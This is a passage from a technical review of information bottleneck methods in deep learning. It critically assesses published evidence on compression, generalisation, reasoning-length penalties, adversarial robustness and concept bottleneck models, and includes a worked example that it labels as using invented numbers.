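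The study's strongest correlation, 0.76 across the same 47 models, involves preference information, which is neither coordinate of the information plane. This correlation is not evidence that compression improves performance. Conklin and colleagues calculate preference information from pairs of answers to the same prompt, measuring how much T reveals about whether raters preferred or rejected an answer. It also correlates with instruction following, at 0.39. The preferred answers in their data are often more correct or relevant, so the measure may partly reflect whether a model can recognise a good answer.

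Conklin's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* describes training on human preferences as changing the target Y to the response people prefer. The measurements only partly support this, because such training consistently raised preference information in Llama models and in Gemma 3, but not in earlier Gemma models.

### Training a language model to compress

None of the models discussed so far was trained with a penalty on I(X;T). In *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization*, Fangyuan Yu (2025) instead proposes minimising the total entropy of the layers while keeping cross-entropy at its lowest achievable value. Yu equates this objective with the information bottleneck because I(X;T) = H(T) in a deterministic network. In practice, the method replaces H(T) with a matrix-based entropy, which reflects how widely the vectors spread.

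Adding this entropy to the loss with a fixed weight often made the representation collapse. Yu's algorithm therefore alternates between two phases. It trains on cross-entropy alone until the loss stops improving, then adds the entropy penalty until the entropy stops falling or the cross-entropy rises too far. The experiment doesn't sweep the trade-off parameter, so it compares two models rather than tracing a curve.

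A 12-layer model trained on 0.73 billion tokens of web text reached a validation loss of 3.15 with this method, compared with 3.31 without it. Its matrix-based entropy was 70.5% lower on average in the eight penalised layers. The result is promising, but it comes from one small model, and lower matrix-based entropy does not necessarily mean a lower I(X;T).

The other main test is less convincing. Yu trained models to multiply numbers of up to three digits and tested them on numbers of four to six digits. The method lowered the cross-entropy from 4.33 to 2.82, a 35% improvement. If these values are in nats, as is usual for such losses, even the lower one is worse than guessing each digit at random, which would give 2.30. In that case, the model had become less confident in its wrong answers without learning to multiply longer numbers. Training was also unstable enough to require early stopping.

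Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, apply a bottleneck to the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. X is now the prompt, T the reasoning and Y the answer. The objective is

I(T;Y|X) − βI(X;T).

The first term, I(T;Y|X), is conditional because the model can still read the prompt when it answers, so T needs to supply only what the prompt doesn't. The chain Y–X–T holds when Y is the correct answer, contrary to Massoli and colleagues' claim that this access breaks it, because the model writes its reasoning from the prompt alone. The first term is therefore zero. For example, the prompt "17 × 24" already determines 408, and the working only makes the answer easier to compute. The term can be positive if Y is the model's own answer, which depends on the reasoning.

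The training reward avoids this difficulty by checking the answer directly:

reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, plus β · Σ ln q(token | earlier reasoning).

Here q is a frozen language model that isn't given the prompt. It has the same role as the reference distribution in VIB, and the penalty for each token is larger the less probable it is under q. If q gave every token the same probability, the penalty would depend only on length. If the penalty averages 1 nat per token before scaling by β, a 5,000-token chain of reasoning loses 0.25 of a point at β = 0.00005 and 0.75 at β = 0.00015, the two settings that Massoli and colleagues compare in most detail.

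The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and the average number of reasoning tokens. The frozen model has 1.5 billion parameters in the first three rows and 7 billion in the last.

| Model | No penalty | β = 0.00005 | β = 0.00015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 44.8%, 6,747 | 46.3%, 5,101 | 45.7%, 4,814 |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 43.8%, 16,961 | 46.1%, 15,737 | 44.5%, 14,458 |
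| DLER-1.5B | 43.7%, 2,799 | 45.0%, 2,621 | 44.2%, 2,484 |
| DLER-7B | 54.4%, 2,468 | 54.5%, 2,076 | 52.9%, 1,640 |

The weaker penalty shortens the reasoning without lowering average accuracy in any of the four models, though many of the gains on single benchmarks are within the margin of error. To test whether the content of the tokens matters, Massoli and colleagues also trained models with a plain length penalty and compared them at nearly equal length. The language-model penalty led to accuracy 2.8 to 3.9 points higher on DeepScaleR and 1.6 points higher on DLER-1.5B. This is good evidence for basing each token's penalty on its predictability, but Massoli and colleagues plot accuracy against length and don't measure either information term.

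An earlier proposal, *Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck* (2025), compresses without requiring shorter reasoning. It assumes that the overall distribution of reasoning stays fixed during training, so H(T) is constant. Lowering I(X;T) then means raising H(T|X), the variety of reasoning the model produces for each prompt. The assumption is doubtful because such training is meant to change what the model writes.

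## Choosing a point on the curve

In the reasoning experiments, the weaker penalty gave higher accuracy and the stronger one gave shorter reasoning. Which is better depends on how much accuracy one would give up to save a token, which the information plane doesn't show. The same problem comes up in every sweep, because each β has its own best point and the objective can't rank points from different values of β. Both the reason for compressing and the measurement used to decide how far to compress have to come from outside the plane.

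### What the compression is for

| Purpose | Held-out measure that should decide |
|---|---|
| A communication limit | Prediction, among networks whose messages fit the limit |
| Better generalisation | Log loss or accuracy on new examples |
| Robustness to altered inputs | Accuracy on the expected alterations, or under strong attacks |
| Interpretability | How well people can read and correct the concepts in T, and what else T reveals |

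Only the first purpose concerns the size of I(X;T). Even then, the choice of point should be based on the length of the actual messages. A sender and receiver who share random numbers can use close to I(X;T) bits per message on average over many messages, but a single short message needs more.

The gap between training and test error is a poor guide to choosing a point that generalises well. A constant encoder has almost no gap because it predicts about equally badly on both sets.

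When the input determines the label, the representation at the corner point fully predicts the label with H(Y) bits of information about the input. In principle, only a channel with capacity below H(Y) justifies compressing further. Interpretability is a weak reason, because below H(Y) bits the objective merges classes arbitrarily.

### Selection rules

The first rule selects the β with the smallest I(X;T) among those whose average validation prediction is within a tolerance of the best in the sweep. The tolerance is set before the sweep and should be no smaller than the uncertainty from random seeds.

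If the information budget is fixed at r, the right β is the one with the best validation prediction among those with I(X;T) ≤ r. An upper bound on I(X;T) is the safe estimate for this check, because a lower bound can be below r even when the true value is above it. The steep penalties from the section on deterministic labels can also be used to target r in a single training run.

The third rule is to choose the β with the best validation score on the downstream task, regardless of either coordinate. It's the right rule for robustness and interpretability, which neither axis measures. For classifiers, it takes less compute with Kudo and colleagues' Flexible VIB, which allows β to be changed after training.

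*Sparsity-Inducing Categorical Prior Improves Robustness of the Information Bottleneck* (2022) picks the β whose validation point lies closest to the corner, which gave about 0.08 for MNIST, 0.04 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for ImageNet. This rule needs no downstream score, but with little training data the best point can lie elsewhere, as in Tishby and Zaslavsky's finite-sample argument. Alemi and colleagues suggested that training data alone might be enough to choose β. In their MNIST sweep, the best β was roughly where averaging predictions over 12 noise draws stopped helping, but they did not study this rule extensively.

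### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose we train a ten-class image classifier with five seeds at each of six values of β. All the numbers in this example are invented. The table gives the mean ± standard deviation across seeds, measured on the validation set.

| β | I(X;T), bits | I(T;Y), bits | Accuracy on blurred images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 11.8 | 2.58 ± 0.03 | 71% ± 2 |
| 0.01 | 6.9 | 2.69 ± 0.02 | 74% ± 1 |
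| 0.03 | 4.6 | 2.72 ± 0.02 | 77% ± 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 2.70 ± 0.02 | 79% ± 1 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.55 ± 0.03 | 81% ± 1 |
| 0.6 | 2.1 | 1.98 ± 0.21 | 62% ± 9 |

With a tolerance of 0.03 bits, a network needs at least 2.69 bits of prediction, and β = 0.1 achieves this with the smallest I(X;T). A budget of 5 bits selects β = 0.03. If the camera often blurs its pictures, the downstream rule selects β = 0.3.

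The averages at β = 0.03 and β = 0.1 differ by 0.02 bits. With five seeds each, the standard error of the difference is 0.013 bits, so the sweep doesn't show that prediction is better at 0.03. The large spread at 0.6 suggests that some seeds got stuck. Comparing only the best seed at each β would favour settings with erratic results, so the rules use averages.

If we adopt the tolerance rule, we then measure the five networks trained at β = 0.1 and five trained at β = 0 once, on 10,000 test images not used for training or selection. The networks trained at β = 0 average 2.56 bits. The compressed networks average 2.67, down from 2.70 on the validation set, which is unsurprising because we used that set to help choose β. If we picked another β because of this result, the test set would become a second validation set.

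### Early evidence on generalisation

Alemi and colleagues gave the first widely cited evidence that a bottleneck can help a deep network. On MNIST, VIB with β = 0.001 had a test error of 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for the same kind of network without regularisation, a difference of 25 images in 10,000. In their runs, dropout reached 1.34% and the confidence penalty, which discourages overconfident predictions, reached 1.36%. But the original paper on the confidence penalty had reported 1.17%, or four more misclassified images than VIB.

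On ImageNet, they trained a small network on features from an existing classifier. Accuracy was 80.12% with β = 0.01, 78.87% with β = 0 and 78.75% with a deterministic bottleneck. The VIB bound on I(X;T) fell from over 10,000 bits at β = 0 to about 45 at β = 0.01. The accuracy gain is larger here, but the comparison doesn't isolate compression. With β = 0 the network can shrink its noise almost to nothing, so both alternatives lacked the noise as well as the penalty. The existing classifier reached 80.4% without a bottleneck.

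### Training one layer at a time

Elad, Haviv and colleagues, in *Direct Validation of the Information Bottleneck Principle for Deep Nets*, tested whether the IB objective can train every layer of a network. They trained the first hidden layer to maximise

I(T;Y) − βI(X;T + noise),

froze it, and did the same for the next layer. Auxiliary networks estimated both terms. At the end they added one linear layer, trained with cross-entropy, to turn the output into class scores. The table gives test accuracy.

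| Training | MNIST, 1% of the data | MNIST, all data | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, all layers together | 85.78% | 97.73% | 58.23% |
| Layer by layer, prediction term only | 85.12% | 97.77% | 60.59% |
| Layer by layer, both terms | 86.57% | 98.09% | 61.75% |

The last two rows differ only in the penalty, which adds 1.45, 0.32 and 1.16 percentage points. It helps most on the smallest training set, as we would expect of a regulariser. On CIFAR-10, about two thirds of the improvement over cross-entropy comes from the layer-by-layer training without the penalty. The table doesn't report the spread across seeds, and 61.75% is a low accuracy for CIFAR-10.

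The penalty may also work for an ordinary reason. For a linear layer with weights W and Gaussian inputs with covariance Σ_X, it equals

½ log |WΣ_XWᵀ + Σ_noise| + constant,

which is smallest when W is zero. Elad and colleagues describe this as a type of weight decay. They add noise only to estimate the penalty, not to the network itself, so shrinking the weights lowers the penalty even though the next layer can scale the activations back up and recover every detail. Their table has no comparison with tuned weight decay.

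### A bound that includes the encoder

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues prove a generalisation bound for learned encoders in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023). Write φ for the trained encoder, S for the training set and n for the number of examples. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

test loss − training loss ≤ √[(I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S) + 1)/n].

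The first term is the information T retains about the input beyond the label. The second, I(φ;S), measures how much the encoder depends on the training examples. If the encoder is learned from other data, as in some transfer learning, the second term is zero. An earlier conjecture used 2^I(X;T) in place of these terms, so one extra bit would have doubled the numerator instead of adding one to it.

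The proof assumes independent examples, a bounded loss and finite sets of possible inputs and encoders. For continuous inputs, Kawaguchi and colleagues bin the representation and add to the bound the largest change in loss that binning can cause. Finer bins reduce this added term but raise the measured information, so the choice of bins can't make the bound arbitrarily small.

The second term accounts for the encoder that memorises labels. In the earlier example with 20% label noise, the encoder that copies the nearest training label retains at most 1 bit about each image. But it stores 60,000 noisy labels, and their random errors alone make I(φ;S) at least 43,000 bits, or 0.72 bits per example. The amount per example doesn't fall with more data, so the bound correctly allows for a persistent gap.

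The first experiment used 216 small networks trained on a five-class problem, with a sampled estimate of I(X;T) held at about half its usual value. A second estimate of I(X;T) had a correlation of 0.37 with the generalisation gap. The sum of the bound's two terms had a correlation of 0.41 with the gap, which explains about a sixth of its variation.

They also trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 without a penalty on I(X;T). The gap had a correlation of 0.71 with the lowest value of I(X;T|Y) in any layer and 0.85 with the lowest sum of both terms. The sum's advantage nearly disappears with rank correlations, which are 0.86 for the best sum and 0.85 for a plain average of I(X;T) over the layers. The networks differed in architecture, weight decay, batch size and training data. Any of these could change both the information and the gap, so the correlations are not evidence that lowering I(X;T) would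 lower test error.

Many networks generalise without compressing, which the theory allows. Alomrani (2021), in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory*, points to invertible networks, whose layers lose no information about the input and which matched the best image classifiers of their time. The ReLU networks of Saxe and colleagues also learned without measured compression. *Recognizable Information Bottleneck* (2023) adds that existing IB methods can't guarantee generalisation in practice because their bounds are too loose. Compression may therefore help a network generalise, but whether it does in a given case has to be tested on held-out data.

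### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered slightly to make a network fail. In the ImageNet experiment, Alemi and colleagues tried to make the classifier label 30 images as soccer balls. The attack succeeded every time against the deterministic networks but only 17 times against VIB, and it needed changes almost seven times as large as against the deterministic version of the same network. On MNIST, however, VIB networks remained surprisingly robust even as β approached zero. Alemi and colleagues attributed this to the form of the encoder and decoder, so the penalty wasn't the only cause.

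Alemi later co-wrote a much less favourable assessment. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, suspected gradient obfuscation, in which a network's loss surface is so flat or irregular that an attack following the gradient misses errors that exist. They found two signs of it on MNIST:

- An attack that may change every pixel by half its range can turn all images the same grey, so no classifier should beat 10%. Some VIB networks did, because the attack had followed unhelpful gradients.
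- With smaller changes, an attack that restarted from enough random points drove VIB's accuracy to zero.

Korshunova and colleagues tested a variant of VIB on CIFAR-10 with a separate reference distribution for each class. Under a strong set of attacks, ordinary networks scored zero, while the best bottleneck network scored 15.8%. Results varied widely among ten seeds, and the researchers called the evidence inconclusive.

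Tests should therefore combine several attacks. AutoAttack, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes as a popular benchmark, runs four attacks with fixed settings. One of them, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients, so gradient obfuscation can't weaken it in the same way.

In recent work, most of the robustness comes from adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a method in which a small network imitates a robust teacher, and adds a second teacher trained on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the version that uses features from both teachers raised accuracy on unaltered images from 83.25% to 84.02%, while accuracy under AutoAttack went from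 51.81% to 51.89%.

The selection criterion is the harmonic mean of ordinary and robust accuracy, which penalises a method that gives up robustness for ordinary accuracy. With the best settings for each method, the mean rose from 63.96 to 64.16. But every network in the comparison was trained adversarially, and the "compression" term measures the distance between the student's features and the teacher's, not I(X;T), so the result favours using a second teacher but doesn't test compression.

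### Concepts that people can check

A concept bottleneck model first predicts attributes that people can name, such as a bird's wing colour, and then predicts the species from them. A user can correct a wrong attribute and see whether the answer improves. Such corrections work badly if the attribute scores also carry other information about the image, a problem known as leakage.

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, added a penalty on the information between the image and the concepts to several existing models. Across the models, five-run averages of class accuracy changed as follows:

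| Dataset | Change in class accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| CUB, birds | +0.4 to +4.7 |
| AwA2, animals | −1.3 to +0.3 |
| aPY, everyday objects and animals | −0.2 to +6.3 |

For one standard model on the bird data, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7% and a leakage score fell from 4.69 to 2.01. These gains are useful, but it isn't clear that compression produced them. Some of the original models compressed more than the penalised ones, and the penalised models also needed a variational approximation that the originals lacked. A comparison of six values of β was inconclusive, so Galliamov and colleagues used 0.5 throughout.

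*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) gives clearer evidence by varying the strength of a penalty on whatever each part of T retains about the image beyond its own concept. Leakage here is the share of uncertainty about omitted attributes that T removes, beyond what the concepts already explain.

| Model | Leakage, MPI3D | Accuracy, MPI3D | Leakage, CUB | Accuracy, CUB |
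|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The task in MPI3D, a set of pictures of simple objects, is to name the object's shape, and the chosen concepts reveal little about it. The unpenalised model succeeded through leakage, using information that its concepts were not supposed to carry. Removing that information makes the explanation more faithful but lowers accuracy, so a selection rule based on accuracy alone would choose the model with the most leakage. On the bird data, the changes in leakage are about as large as the variation between runs.

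Nobody has labels for the omitted attributes outside such experiments, so Almudévar and colleagues looked for substitute measures of leakage that need only the concept labels. One score, based on whether parts of T are more correlated with each other than their concepts are, had rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.90 with the measured leakage. It can help choose the penalty on validation data.

### Separating compression from other causes

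Much of this evidence is still open to Amjad and Geiger's objection that the gains could come from noise, the decoder and the variational bounds rather than from lower I(X;T). To test the role of noise, we can train one network with the same fixed noise at β = 0 and at several positive values of β. We also need to limit the size of the encoder's outputs, because otherwise the network at β = 0 can make them large enough to drown out the noise. If the gain already appears at β = 0, compression didn't cause it. Almost all of flexible VIB's gain in accuracy was already present at β = 0.

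Weight decay and dropout need as many tuning runs as β. It then helps to compare networks with the same weight decay but different measured I(X;T), and networks with the same measured I(X;T) but different weight decay. Compression is the better explanation if test error rises and falls with I(X;T) in the first comparison and stays level in the second.

A bottleneck layer can also help for reasons unrelated to its capacity. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network to predict ten-dimensional signals generated by three-dimensional systems. The network could predict systems it had never seen only when it had a bottleneck layer. But the best layer had ten units, as many as the input has dimensions. Because the recurrent weights were fixed, the layer was also the only part that learned a representation,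 so removing it removed the learned representation along with the constraint. Replacing it with a wide trained layer would separate the effect of the constraint from the effect of learning a representation.

The most direct test uses inputs with a known distracting feature and measures whether T retains it. Korshunova and colleagues built a test in which the sign of one feature always gives the label, and the sign of a second, more easily altered feature agrees with the label 90% of the time. An optimal encoder needs only 1 bit, from the first feature. Their VIB classifier used both features, and small changes to the second were enough to make it misclassify inputs. Because the network had missed the optimum, this result counts against the training method more than against the IB objective.
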